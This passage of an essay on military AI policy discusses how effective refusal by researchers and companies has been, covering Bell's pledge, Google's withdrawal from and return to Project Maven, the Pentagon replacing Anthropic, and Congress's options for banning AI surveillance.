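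The word "knowingly" in Bell's pledge would have limited its effect even if thousands had signed. A surgeon who implants electrodes to treat depression is not violating anyone's rights, and may never learn that an intelligence agency has read the resulting papers. Edward Hammond, a biology-policy consultant, told Scientific American that DARPA is good at finding people already working on questions it cares about "for other reasons." These researchers can sign the pledge in good conscience and keep their grants.

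Refusing to take part can delay a program when few people have the skills it needs. James Giordano, who advised DARPA on SUBNETS, thought it might not matter much who paid for the research, since anyone can use published results for their own ends. Ling went further and argued that if the United States did not do controversial science, somebody else would. Both arguments have some force, but building a brain implant is much harder than reading about one, and armies need people with the skill to do it. REMIND, for instance, funded teams at just two universities. If both had refused, DARPA would have had to find or train other people who could record memory signals from a living hippocampus, which might have taken years. Two refusals would not have delayed a program on reaction times, because hundreds of laboratories study them.

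A pledge can also make refusal respectable. A young researcher who turns down a grant alone may look naive or difficult, but refusing is easier for one who can point to senior colleagues who follow the same rule. The signers of Bell's pledge would have had more influence with a procedure for deciding doubtful cases. Without one, each had to judge privately whether a project was likely to contribute to torture or an illegal war.

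### Google leaves Project Maven and comes back

Employees of AI companies have had more success, at least with their own employers. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, and hired Google to help. Google's involvement became widely known inside the company the next year. Several thousand employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end it, and about a dozen resigned.

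In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract, which ran until 2019. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The employees had forced the change, as Google had wanted more military business and would very probably have stayed otherwise. But the contract was tiny by Google's standards, and experienced AI engineers were scarce and could easily find jobs elsewhere, so giving up the contract may have done Google less harm than losing engineers.

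After Google withdrew, the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, of which Palantir became the most important. By 2026 Maven had grown from a tool for examining video into the targeting system that the military used in Iran. Google's withdrawal may have slowed the project for a time, and it spared Google's engineers from working on something they thought was wrong, but it did not stop the Pentagon from using AI to find targets.

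The promise did not last either, as Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should cooperate on national security, which is close to what Ling had said about brain research. By July, Google had a new Pentagon award. Employees had won the original policy, but management could change it without asking them and did so once the market looked different.

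In 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, which was a milder protest than resigning. A brief can help a judge understand why engineers distrust a weapon, but it hurts an employer much less than losing the people who train its models.

### When refusal moves the work to someone else

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic, as it had replaced Google on Maven. In both cases, several other companies could do roughly the same job, and some wanted it.

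Refusal has more effect when the supplier is hard to replace, though a supplier with a technical lead may become replaceable once a competitor catches up. Refusal also works better when people coordinate, because several hundred engineers who threaten to leave at once can delay a product, while a single resignation just creates a vacancy.

Refusal can have some value even when the work moves to another supplier. Finding that supplier takes time, during which Congress or the press may take an interest. The replacement may also perform worse, which is good if the use was harmful but bad if the original model would have helped troops avoid killing civilians. Refusal can also inform the public. Without the Maven protest, far fewer people would have known in 2018 that the Pentagon was using commercial AI to examine drone video.

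Refusal also risks driving out the most careful suppliers and leaving the least careful ones. A company that refuses to supply its model for autonomous weapons because it makes too many mistakes may be replaced by one that has tested its model less. This risk is a reason to refuse particular uses and keep talking about the rest, as Anthropic tried to do, but it is a poor reason to help with a use the supplier believes is unsafe, since the supplier's participation would not make the model more reliable.

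### What Congress has done about military AI

Congress can forbid a use regardless of who the supplier is, which no employee or company can do. With military AI, it has mostly asked for tests and information. The fiscal 2026 defense act, for example, requires waiver notices, yearly reports and an assessment framework. The act also requires the Department to keep AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek off its systems, with some exceptions, but this ban is based on who made the model and does not restrict what the Department may do with an American one.

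The House and Senate committees' fiscal 2027 proposals on targeting software and the weapons review have no force until the two chambers agree on one text. Even then, they would not ban autonomous weapons or settle the argument over an any-lawful-use clause. Congress would have to act separately to impose Anthropic's two limits on every supplier.

Section 8131 would probably not stop the Department from using a modern AI model to combine an American's purchases, travel and messages, much as Poindexter had imagined for TIA. Congress defined the banned program by its name and included any "successor," but a new system built by different people for a different office would probably not count as one.

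A ban on AI surveillance would therefore have to describe the prohibited conduct. Congress could, for example, bar the Department from spending money on the use of AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data without a court order. The rule would apply equally to Anthropic, OpenAI and little-known contractors, and renaming a project would not avoid it. Congress would then have to decide, as it did in 2003, whether to exempt classified intelligence programs. If it did, it would need cleared staff to track the programs that used the exemption, because the public could not.
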